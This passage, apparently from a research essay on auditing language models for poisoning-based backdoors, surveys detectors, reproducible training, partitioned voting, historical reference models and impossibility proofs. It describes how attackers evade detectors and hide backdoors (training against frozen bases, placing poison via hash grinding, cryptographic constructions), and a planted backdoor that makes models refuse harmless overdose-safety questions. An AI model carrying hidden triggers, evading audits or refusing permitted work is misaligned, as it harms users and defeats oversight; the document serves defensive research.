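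Two of the detectors use gradients to search for a trigger. After conservative training, the search can reach the true trigger, but the trigger's loss is too high for the detector to recognise it (about 5.0 in one example, compared with 0.6 after moderate training). After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, and nearby gradients give the search almost no direction. The third detector is a classifier that was trained on 100 other models, half of them clean. These models are a hidden reference, and aggressive training moved the suspect's weights far outside the range they covered.

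These were small classifiers, and current detectors work differently, so the percentages don't carry over, but the concern still applies. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples and trained all their models until the backdoor was fully learned, conditions that favour memorising the trigger. They note that an attacker could also train the backdoor to ignore close but inexact triggers, which would make partly reconstructed triggers less useful.

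An attacker can also train directly against a detector. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to match a frozen copy of the base on all clean inputs. This usually worked for the negative-tone payload, which kept an average attack success rate of about 68%, excluding the failed 8B models. For backdoors that suppress refusals, the average fell to about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models trained without this requirement. For UNMASK, Wang and colleagues added a penalty during poisoning to reduce the trigger's influence on the first predictions. In the one setting they tested, the penalty cut the attack success rate from 82% to 6%.

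Hiding a backdoor can therefore weaken it, but these few attempts don't show that it always does. Some backdoors are also provably undetectable under certain assumptions.

### Backdoors learned from pretraining text

In all the language-model tests described here, the researchers added the backdoor to a model that someone had already pretrained, nearly always by fine-tuning. Correlated contamination is most worrying when the backdoor comes from pretraining text or a compromised base, and the amount of poison can then be much smaller:

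| Study | Stage of training | Share of data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 50% |
| Hughes and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 1% to 10% |
| Wang and colleagues, second attack | Fine-tuning | 1% |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.1% |
| Souly and colleagues, 13-billion-parameter model | Pretraining | 0.00016% |

When poison makes up only a small share of the training data, any method that relies on memorised text has a serious problem. As a rough guide, suppose that a model produces a piece of text about as often as it appeared in training. This fits the fine-tuned models fairly well, since half of their training examples contained the trigger, as did 42% to 95% of their outputs. On this assumption, the chance that any of 510 outputs from Souly and colleagues' largest model would contain the poison is about 1 in 1,200, rising to only 15% for 100,000 outputs.

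Poisoned text is more likely to appear in outputs from the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, 510 outputs give about a 40% chance of at least one poisoned passage, and 20,000 outputs should contain about 20. Their most effective poisoned documents stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose, so a single leaked passage could reveal both the trigger and the payload.

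The scanner would need two changes to find such a passage. It prompts the model with chat markers because those came just before the trigger in the fine-tuning examples, but web pages don't contain them. The auditor could instead prompt with the marker that begins a document, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did for one of their models. The scanner would also need to keep smaller groups of similar outputs, because it keeps only the largest, and 20 poisoned passages among 20,000 would almost certainly be in a smaller one.

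These estimates could be too high or too low. A model may memorise repetitive poison unusually well, which would help the auditor, but post-training may make the model less likely to reproduce any web text.

The look-up doesn't depend on memorisation. In Hu and colleagues' 4B agents, the rare trigger produced the malicious command on 1.8% of single attempts. Trying the trigger on 150 prompts would give about a 93% chance of seeing the command at least once, and clean agents never produced it. An auditor who knew what command to look for could therefore recognise the trigger easily, but the trigger is a long random string that no practical list of candidates would include. Trying strings close to the trigger may not help much either, since continued clean pretraining made Souly and colleagues' model less sensitive to them.

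Input monitoring avoids both the memorisation problem and the need to guess. Keenan and colleagues found some evidence that it can detect a backdoor the model has only partly learned. Early in the training of one Llama model, the trigger worked on only 48% of prompts, but monitoring already had an AUROC of 0.987 on the prompts where it did work.

Their image-classifier results are less encouraging. On a scale where 1 is a perfect defence, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged about 0.93 with 5% of the training data poisoned and 0.63 with 0.1% poisoned. Part of that drop may come from the scale, because a defence scores higher the more it reduces the attack success rate, and a weak attack leaves less to reduce. It is still unknown whether the method would work on a language model that learned its backdoor from a few hundred web pages.

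## Building a reference the attacker could not reach

An auditor who can't trust any existing reference could build one from material the attacker had no chance to alter. Security researchers have solved a similar problem for compilers. A compiler translates human-readable source code into an executable, the instructions that a computer runs. Like a base model, a compiler can pass hidden behaviour on to whatever people make with it.

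### A backdoor with no trace in the source code

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a C compiler that he had altered in two ways. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password Thompson knew. When it compiled the C compiler itself, it added both alterations to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code, and anyone who recompiled that clean source with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler.

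Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect this attack. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T another compiler from a different source. Write c(s, T) for the executable that T produces from s. When A's developers used A to compile itself, as many do, the auditor computes

B = c(s, T)

C = c(s, B)

and checks whether C is identical to A, bit for bit.

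A and B contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But if both are faithful translations of s, they behave the same way and should produce the same executable when they compile s. The auditor can confirm beforehand that A reproduces itself, in which case B should produce A too. If A contains Thompson's alterations and T doesn't add them, C will lack them and won't match A.

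T can be slow, lack features, or even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this one compilation. If T inserted some other backdoor into B that changed the result, C would differ from A and the auditor would investigate. For a false match, the attacker must have planted matching backdoors in both A and T, and if the auditor repeats the test with several compilers, the attacker must have reached all of them. Knight and Leveson found that separate programs share mistakes, but Wheeler argues that this matters less here because the compilers have to agree on only one input and are very unlikely to contain the same self-copying code by accident.

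The check depends on exact reproducibility because no general procedure can decide whether two different executables behave identically, while comparing two files bit by bit is easy. Wheeler tested the method on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, with another compiler, icc, as T. At first the files differed because GCC's build process had copied a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it. Once he corrected this, they matched. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source.

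### What neural network training lacks

In a language model, the training data and training code correspond to the source code, and the weights to the executable. Repeating the training doesn't normally give identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even a correct re-run may therefore fail to match bit for bit.

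Using a different "compiler" is also harder. Source code determines what a program should do with every input, but training data doesn't determine this for a model. Two architectures trained on the same text will therefore produce models that legitimately differ, and an auditor has no reason to expect an exact match.

The most important difference is where the attacker puts the malicious part. Thompson's alterations were missing from the compiler's source code, so rebuilding from that source with a clean compiler removed them. Poisoned documents are in the training data, so repeating the training faithfully will reproduce the backdoor. Retraining on the data the developer declared can expose data that a developer or an insider added secretly, but not poison in the declared data.

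### Verifiable training records

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that developers give an auditor a training transcript, which includes the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The auditor retrains a few segments between checkpoints, allowing for small numerical differences. For the other segments, the auditor can check whether each checkpoint predicts the data it was just trained on unusually well, since models briefly memorise recent data. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the cost of training. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient test will almost certainly miss a false record that differs in only a few data points, which is enough for some backdoors.

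Exact replay can catch such small changes. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that every step gives identical results on different kinds of hardware. Their software fixes the order of every sum and the order in which the model sees its data. Anyone can replay one of the 80,957 training steps on an ordinary computer and check the result against the published record.

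A single auditor can't replay the whole run, so the chance of catching secret poison depends on how the attacker spread it. Suppose an auditor replays a random 1% of the steps. If the attacker added one poisoned document to each of 250 steps, the auditor has a 92% chance of replaying at least one of those steps. If the attacker put all 250 documents into ten steps, the chance is about 10%, although a backdoor learned in so few steps might not last. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps until they cover the whole run.

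Training this way took about five times as long as with ordinary software, and the team used only 400 billion tokens. The model averaged 50.1 on a standard set of ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on ten times as much text.

Methods that use less compute provide less certainty. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and accepts differences within a measured range of normal numerical variation. In OPEN-1B's main training phase, a 1,680-token poisoned document would make up less than 0.04% of one step's data, so its effect on the gradient might fall within such a range. *ReplayAudit* (2026) replays only selected intervals, so it has only some probability of checking the step that contains the poisoned document.

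Even a perfect record shows only which data the developer used. About 80% of OPEN-1B's training mix comes from Common Crawl, through DCLM and an educational subset of FineWeb. If an attacker poisoned those web pages, every step would pass the audit, but the model could still have the backdoor.

### Splitting the data so that one document affects one vote

Another approach is to assume that some of the data may be poisoned and limit how many models each poisoned document can affect. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into k parts, train a separate model on each part, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each example to a part using only the example's content. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

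Suppose the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. Each poisoned part can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After ρ such changes the gap is n₁ − n₂ − 2ρ, so the winner can't fall behind as long as

ρ ≤ (n₁ − n₂) / 2.

The right-hand side, rounded down, is the number of poisoned parts the vote tolerates. If the gap is even, an attacker could force a tie, so Levine and Feizi subtract one more vote from the gap when their tie-breaking rule would favour the other answer.

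With 21 parts and a unanimous vote, the limit is 10 poisoned parts (21/2, rounded down). A vote of 15 to 6 tolerates four, and a vote of 11 to 10 tolerates none. The bound also applies to removing poison, so the auditor doesn't need to know whether the data is clean. If the vote is unanimous and the attacker has reached at most 10 parts, removing all the poison would leave the answer unchanged.

The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which a single document can take over a part. Real backdoors usually need more. If a part needs about 250 poisoned documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, an attacker needs 11 × 250 = 2,750 to control a majority of the 21 parts. This assumes that the attacker can choose where each document lands, which is easy if the hash function is public. The attacker can change a word and recompute the hash until the document lands in the desired part, which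 takes 21 attempts on average. If the hash function were secret, the documents would spread roughly evenly across the parts, and the attacker would need about 5,250 to put 250 in a typical part.

The figure of 250 is an empirical assumption, not part of the guarantee, and a more complex payload may need far more documents. Even 2,750 isn't a large number for an attacker who posts comments automatically. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues estimated for pages with comment sections, it would take about 69,000 comments. Splitting the data this way means the attacker needs about eleven times as many documents, which makes the attack harder but still feasible.

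Splitting the data also weakens each model. Levine and Feizi tested image classifiers and could split the data into more parts when the images were easier to classify. For at least half of the test images, the vote could tolerate more than 500 inserted examples on a set of handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no other defence can do better by more than a constant factor, if its conjecture is correct and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

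For language models, the loss from splitting the corpus depends on its size. Dividing OPEN-1B's 450 billion tokens among 21 models would give each about 21 billion, enough for roughly one billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would give each model about 476 billion, enough for 24 billion parameters. Voting works best when answers come from a short list, such as multiple-choice options or the next token, because two models rarely write the same paragraph.

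### Why a shared base model removes the protection

The derivation assumes that each vote depends on only one part of the data. Starting all 21 models from one pretrained base and fine-tuning each on its own part would take much less compute, but it would break this assumption, because one poisoned document in the base's training data could influence all 21 votes.

If the base already has the capital-city backdoor and the fine-tuning doesn't remove it, all 21 models will answer Quito when the trigger is present. The formula still gives a tolerance of ten parts, but that tolerance covers only poison in the fine-tuning data, not anything already in the base.

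Levine and Feizi accept a similar limitation in one of their methods. To make each model more accurate, they train it on all the images but only its own part's labels. They claim protection for this version only against attackers who change labels, because every model depends on the same images. For language models, the same problem would arise if a single teacher model had rewritten the text in every part.

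### Separate data owners

Data is sometimes already divided among the people who collected it. Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) designed *SafeNet* for organisations that want to train a model together without revealing their data. When 20 owners pooled their data in the usual way, an attacker who controlled one of them could plant a backdoor with an ASR of 100%. In SafeNet, each owner trains a separate model, and the system discards models with low accuracy and takes a vote among the rest. SafeNet withstood attackers who controlled up to nine of the 20 owners.

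*Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) tested a similar method on images. On CIFAR-10 pictures that contained a trigger, accuracy was 12.3% with ordinary training and 93.4% with one classifier per contributor.

These results depend on the owners being separate. An attacker who opens 11 accounts can look like 11 contributors, and two honest organisations may have copied the same poisoned web page. SafeNet also allows transfer learning, in which owners adapt an already trained model. If they all adapt the same one, a backdoor in it can affect every vote.

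### Text written before the attack

An auditor can also avoid poison by training the reference model only on text that existed before the attacker began. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about seven billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens. An attacker who posts comments on today's websites can't reach genuine text from those periods.

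Other projects use more recent cutoffs. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project for old Polish texts, ChronoGPT has a separate checkpoint for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. If an auditor suspects an attack that began in 2023, the 2022 checkpoint is a more useful reference than a model with a 1930 cutoff, because its training data includes text from the modern web.

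Later text is hard to keep out. The 1930 model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its developers filtered the corpus for anachronisms. Later text can enter through a wrong date in a library record or a modern introduction to an old book. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages can also insert modern facts. On the web, an attacker could give a new page an old date, so it is safer to rely on a copy that an archive saved before the cutoff than on the date on the page.

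Developers usually check a date limit by testing what the model knows. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), for example, a model with a 1999 cutoff failed to name the winner of any of the five later US presidential elections tested. This is good evidence that it hadn't seen large amounts of later text, but a few hundred poisoned pages with false dates would probably not affect the result.

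Post-training can also introduce modern influence. To turn the 1930 model into a chat assistant, its developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. An auditor who wants to avoid modern models should use the version before this training. Luo and colleagues limit the answers in their instruction data to vocabulary from historical documents. This should keep out a modern trigger word, but not a slanted opinion expressed in old-fashioned language.

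Training the reference model on a curated collection such as Common Corpus is another way to avoid the open web. It would remove most opportunities for an attacker who posts comments, while keeping modern text. The protection depends on who can add documents to the collection's sources. A public code repository, for instance, may be as easy to poison as a comment section.

### How capable the reference has to be

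Wheeler's trusted compiler needs to compile only one program, and a reference model likewise needs to be competent only at the behaviour the auditor is testing. A model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier should be able to name the capital of Peru, so it could expose the backdoor in the capital-city example, but it would be nearly useless for detecting insecure code. When its developers gave it examples of Python programs and asked for new ones, every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example.

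The developers also trained a modern twin on FineWeb text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The 1930 model scored lower on average, but removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models scored similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Much of the gap therefore comes from missing knowledge, which matters only for some payloads.

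An auditor can partly correct for a weak reference by measuring how much a candidate trigger t changes each model's answer:

score(x, t) = [S(x with t) − S(x)] − [R(x with t) − R(x)].

S and R are the probabilities that the suspect and the reference give to a particular answer. Suppose "Quartz ledger:" raises the suspect's probability of answering Quito from 0.02 to 0.97 and the reference's from 0.05 to 0.06. The score is 0.94, even though the reference was less accurate to begin with.

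This correction works only if the reference handles the candidate about as well as a clean version of the suspect would. Suppose the candidate is the instruction "Give a deliberately wrong answer". A capable clean model will follow it, but a weak reference may ignore it, in which case a clean suspect will get a high score. Random strings don't cause this problem, because they have no meaning. The problem is serious for slang, the names of current politicians and other triggers with an innocent modern meaning, because that meaning is missing from a historical model's training data.

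The reference model can probably also be less capable if we compare probabilities instead of written answers. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when writing their own. The subject favoured the historical models, so the result may not carry over to modern topics.

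None of these projects tested its model as a reference for finding backdoors. The 1930 model and its modern twin would suit such a test. Researchers could train another copy of the twin on poisoned web text, then measure how often comparison with the historical model reveals the backdoor and how often it falsely flags the clean twin.

### Searching an open corpus for a trigger

Some developers publish their training data along with the weights. Donaghy and colleagues name OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as examples. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can search the published data for it, though a published corpus can still be contaminated.

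For a rare phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the auditor can simply search for every document that contains it and read them. A common word needs a comparison. If the trigger appears in nₜ documents, the payload in nₚ documents, and the corpus has N documents in total, then the number expected to contain both by chance is

nₜ × nₚ / N.

OPEN-1B's data has about 332 million documents. If a trigger word appears in one million of them and a payload phrase in 3,000, about nine should contain both by chance. Finding 250 would be a strong reason to read them, although words on related subjects also appear together for innocent reasons.

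Searching the reference model's training data for the trigger can help even when the suspect's own training data is secret. If the trigger is absent from all of the reference's data, the reference can't have learned that exact trigger from it, and the auditor can use the reference with more confidence for this one test. The search has to cover post-training data as well as the pretraining corpus. The auditor also needs some assurance that the published data is what the reference's developer used, which a verifiable training record can provide.

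A search for exact text can still fail if the auditor has found only something related to the real trigger, as with the politicians' names in Hughes and colleagues' experiments. The auditor should therefore search for related names and phrases too. Triggers such as input length have no text to search for.

If the search finds suspicious documents, a reproducible training run could give the auditor an unusually good reference. OPEN-1B's developers published a fixed data order and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so an auditor could find when the model first saw the documents, return to the last checkpoint before that, and continue training without them. The new model would share the original's architecture, its earlier weights and nearly all of its later data, so any large difference on triggered prompts would probably come from the removed documents. Donaghy and colleagues did not try this.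 If the documents appeared early, retraining would take nearly as much compute as the original run, though training both versions for a few thousand steps might be enough to show a difference.

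## What no test can establish

Retraining a model without suspicious documents can show that they caused a behaviour, but not why someone wrote them. People often call backdoors "undetectable", and they may mean any of three claims, which rest on different assumptions.

| Claim | What the auditor has | What the attacker controls | What the claim assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement can't show whether anyone planted a shared behaviour | All the models and unlimited computing power | Some of the training text | Ordinary text could have produced the same models |
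| Some backdoors are too hard to detect in practice | The full weights and the training data | The training process or its random numbers | Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer |
| Detection depends on what the defender may see and do | The model and one suspicious input | The whole model, but not the choice of trigger | The type of model and, for the negative result, standard cryptography |

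### Two worlds with the same models

Suppose the suspect and all its references agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the message begins with "Quartz ledger:". In one world, an attacker posted 250 web pages to teach them this. In the other, "Quartz ledger:" opens a party game in which the host must accept whatever the player says, and fans posted 250 transcripts. The pages are word-for-word the same in both worlds, and the developers use the same settings and random numbers, so they get identical models.

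Now take any test that looks only at the models, and let a be the probability that it raises an alarm on these ones. In the party-game world every alarm is false, so the false-alarm rate is a. In the attack world the miss rate is 1 − a. Youden's J is therefore

J = 1 − a − (1 − a) = 0,

which is the score for guessing. More references or better tools for reading weights can't help, because they have the same models to work with in both worlds. If the two worlds produce similar but not identical models, the best possible J is the total variation distance between them, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of outcomes.

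By testing the models, an auditor could still discover that the phrase makes them accept wrong answers, but not where the behaviour came from. Publishing the training data wouldn't reveal its origin either, since the pages are identical. The auditor would need to know who wrote them and why.

An auditor may still have good reason to think that one world is more likely. By Bayes' rule, after seeing the models M,

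odds of planting = [P(M | planted) / P(M | ordinary)] × [P(planted) / P(ordinary)].

If a random string makes an agent upload passwords, the first ratio is enormous, because training on ordinary text almost never produces that behavior. But the auditor knows this from experience of what people write, and can't learn it by comparing models that all behave the same way.

Both worlds occur in practice. Criminals planted the scam addresses that Chen and colleagues studied, while nobody planted "vegetative electron microscopy". Researchers explained both with evidence from outside the models: lists of known scam sites and papers from the 1950s. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that image classifiers trained on clean data often contain natural counterparts of planted backdoors, such as a small patch that works as a trigger.

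### A trigger as an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make a related argument about training data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels correct. The trained classifier tended to label any picture with an added hat as a cat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on unaltered data label it "tennis ball". They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. Their examples support this conclusion but don't prove it.

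To make detection possible, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature φ is a function that gives 1 if an input has some property and 0 if it doesn't. Let g_φ(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k other training examples have it, where a higher output means more confidence in the example's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more example:

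s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k).

If p training examples contain the trigger, the assumption is that

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_φ(αp) + δ

for every other feature φ that also appears in p examples. Here α is the share of the data used to train each trial model, and δ is a positive margin. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the margin is large enough compared with the error in estimating strength, the poisoned examples are the unique solution to a search for the strongest feature. They justify the assumption by pointing out that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger.

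The full search is too slow to run, so the CIFAR-10 experiments used an approximation. In eight attack settings, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%. The assumption failed at first in one setting with 5% poisoning. Each trial model was trained on half the dataset, which already contained so much poison that one more poisoned example made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training the trial models on 30% of the data fixed this.

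This helps someone who has the training set and can train many models (100,000 small ones for each setting), but not an auditor who has only the finished language models. The assumption is also doubtful for web text. A software licence copied onto 250 pages teaches a model a very specific response to the licence's opening words, and may be as strong a feature as a backdoor planted with 250 documents.

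*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) proves a general limit on detectors that must work for every possible distribution of clean data and every attack that differs enough from it. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, any such detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean distribution and attack, even if it is given the training data and the exact clean distribution. With finitely many possible examples, a guarantee is possible in principle, but for CIFAR-10 an error rate of 10% would require at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images.

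This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't contradict the success of detectors aimed at particular attacks. For instance, a detector that knows the clean distribution can succeed if poisoned examples never resemble clean ones. Pichler and colleagues conclude that every useful detector has to assume something about the attacker or the data. One such assumption is that whatever related models agree on is normal, and correlated contamination makes it false.

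### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

An attacker who controls training can hide a backdoor even from an auditor with clean references. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

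Their definition compares two training procedures. Let h be a classifier from the honest procedure and h̃ one from the attacker's. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

| P(A(h̃) = alarm) − P(A(h) = alarm) |

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A test may train its own models with the honest procedure, so the definition already allows for a large pool of clean references. This is a different failure from cancellation, where one clean reference would be enough to expose the backdoor on a triggered input.

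Goldwasser and colleagues prove two kinds of result:

- **An auditor who can only query the model.** The attacker can backdoor any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The altered classifier treats part of each input as a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A valid signature changes the output. Without the key, no efficient method can find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ.
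- **An auditor who also has the weights.** The proofs cover two kinds of small network with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker draws those weights from a distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. For networks that use cosine functions, detecting this is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) that also underlie modern cryptography. For networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, it depends on the hardness of finding a faint sparse pattern in noisy data.

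In the second case, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who replayed the training record would therefore find nothing wrong unless they could also check whether the random numbers were genuine.

Neither of the two small networks is close to a modern language model, in which training changes every layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the approach to some deep networks with a frozen random first layer. Even a test with unlimited computing power can detect these backdoors at most slightly better than guessing. The paper also reports a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction, where someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model better than the backdoor does. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural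 Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that its construction requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled programs.

### Whether this reaches someone who only posts documents

An attacker who posts web pages can't choose a developer's random numbers or write the model's weights, so these proofs don't apply. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning data would probably leave detectable traces, though they don't prove it.

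*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result. Suppose the rule that decides which inputs are triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training installs the backdoor, then training is itself a method for learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately, so an attacker can't use such labels to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

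Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs x were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and an input was a trigger if

(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512,

where the weights w were secret. When w picked out a single position in the list, 10,000 triggers were enough to install the backdoor with an accuracy of 86% to 94%, and a defender recovered the rule with an accuracy of 85% to 93%. When all 16 weights were random, both sides stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. The models had memorised many of their training examples but hadn't learned a rule that worked on new ones.

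This is reassuring about elaborate triggers, but it does little to help an auditor who has never seen the trigger. Kaneko's defender starts with labelled triggers and reconstructs the rule, which is a different task from finding out whether a model has a backdoor. The rule for "Quartz ledger:" is trivial to learn from examples, but the string is hard to find without them because it is one of about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings in the vocabulary of Khilar's model. If only the exact string works, an auditor who can only query the model and tries a billion four-token strings has about a 1 in 6 billion chance of finding it.

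A poster may therefore not need cryptography. But a secret string lacks the guarantee that Goldwasser and colleagues prove, because it may be recoverable from the weights, as memorised triggers were with Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover some kinds of poisoning, including inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key. It doesn't clearly cover Hu and colleagues' most effective documents either, since those state the rule in prose instead of teaching it through labels.

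### When the defender has a suspicious input

Finding a backdoor in a model is harder than deciding whether a particular input triggers one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the easier task as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
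3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f at x* and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f and a random input or f* and x*, and must decide which.

The defender sees the function's full description, and both functions must belong to a class agreed in advance. A class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability whatever the attacker does.

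It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x*. If the order were reversed, f could contain an odd exception at x*, and f* could have the exception somewhere else. The "backdoored" function would then be the one with the exception removed, and Christiano and colleagues show that the defender might do no better than guess. Similarly, an auditor who compares a clean suspect with a contaminated pool can find that the clean model is the outlier.

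With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender collects the function's answers on random inputs, uses them to predict its answer on the suspicious input, and repeats the process with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender rejects the input. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch this way because the random samples are less likely to include inputs that trigger it.

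In effect, the defender builds a reference from the suspect model itself. A backdoor shared with every related model wouldn't cancel out, because the comparison uses no related model. But the method wouldn't distinguish a rare, innocent exception from a planted one.

Whether a defender with realistic computing power can detect the trigger depends on the class of functions the model comes from. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defender can detect the trigger. For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check how deep in the tree the suspicious input ends up. For general circuits of moderate size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, assuming the existence of one-way functions and a form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. But a defender who had the secret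 key used to build the original function could still find the trigger easily.

Neither result transfers directly to poisoned web text. The positive result is weaker there because real attackers choose their triggers instead of receiving them at random. The negative result assumes an attacker who writes the function directly, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled construction.

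A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that this is possible for some tasks. Whether it is possible depends on properties of the correct answers, not on the model. So a defender may be able to disable a backdoor even if it is provably undetectable.

### Judging the behaviour itself

An auditor may not need to know where a behaviour came from. If a model does something harmful, the auditor can reject the model whether an attacker planted the behaviour or it arose by accident. The auditor checks each output against a standard of acceptable behaviour instead of measuring the distance between the suspect and its references. If six models all produce the same output and it violates the standard, all six fail, even though they agree.

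This works well for the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, which download a script from an attacker's server and run it. A rule against running unrequested code from unknown sources covers this payload, no matter how many other models behave the same way.

The auditor still has to see the behaviour before judging it. If a fraction ε of test prompts activates it, the chance that m independent tests all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When ε is 1 in 10,000, the chance that 10,000 tests all miss it is 37%, and when the trigger is a random string, it is almost 100%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that tests of outputs alone are unreliable when mε is around 1 or less, although examining the model's internals can sometimes overcome this limit. For agents, software that blocks unknown downloads is also a practical way around the problem, because it applies the rule every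 time the agent acts and nobody has to find the trigger first.

A political slant is harder to judge. Suppose a model writes negatively about one politician in 70% of its answers and about a rival in 40%. The gap could be bias, or it could reflect what the two politicians have done. An auditor can check factual claims against records, but there is no agreed neutral tone. Similar scores from other models, such as 68% and 41%, would not rule out bias, because a shared poisoned source would produce the same agreement.

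An irrelevant trigger can make the judgement easier. If "Quartz ledger:" makes a model harsher about a politician, the auditor doesn't need a theory of political neutrality, because the phrase shouldn't change the answer at all. The auditor only has to compare the model's own answers with and without the phrase. This standard fails when the trigger is the politician's name, since the name should affect the answer.

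A refusal can be a backdoor in one model and a policy in another. One of Wu and colleagues' backdoors makes a model refuse harmless questions about overdose safety, which a cautious developer might also choose to have its model refuse. If every reference model also refuses them, the developers may have used the same poisoned dataset or made the same cautious choice.

A published policy settles some of these cases. If the developer says the model should answer such questions, the refusal is a fault whatever its origin. If the policy doesn't cover them, the auditor has to ask the developer. A drug-advice charity could reject the model anyway because its users need the answers, but it would have learned only that the model is unsuitable for them.

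The origin of the refusals still affects what needs to be done next. If they came from a policy, the developer can change it openly and no further work is needed. But if they came from a poisoned dataset, every other model trained on it may need checking, and the same attacker may have planted a second trigger that nobody has found.
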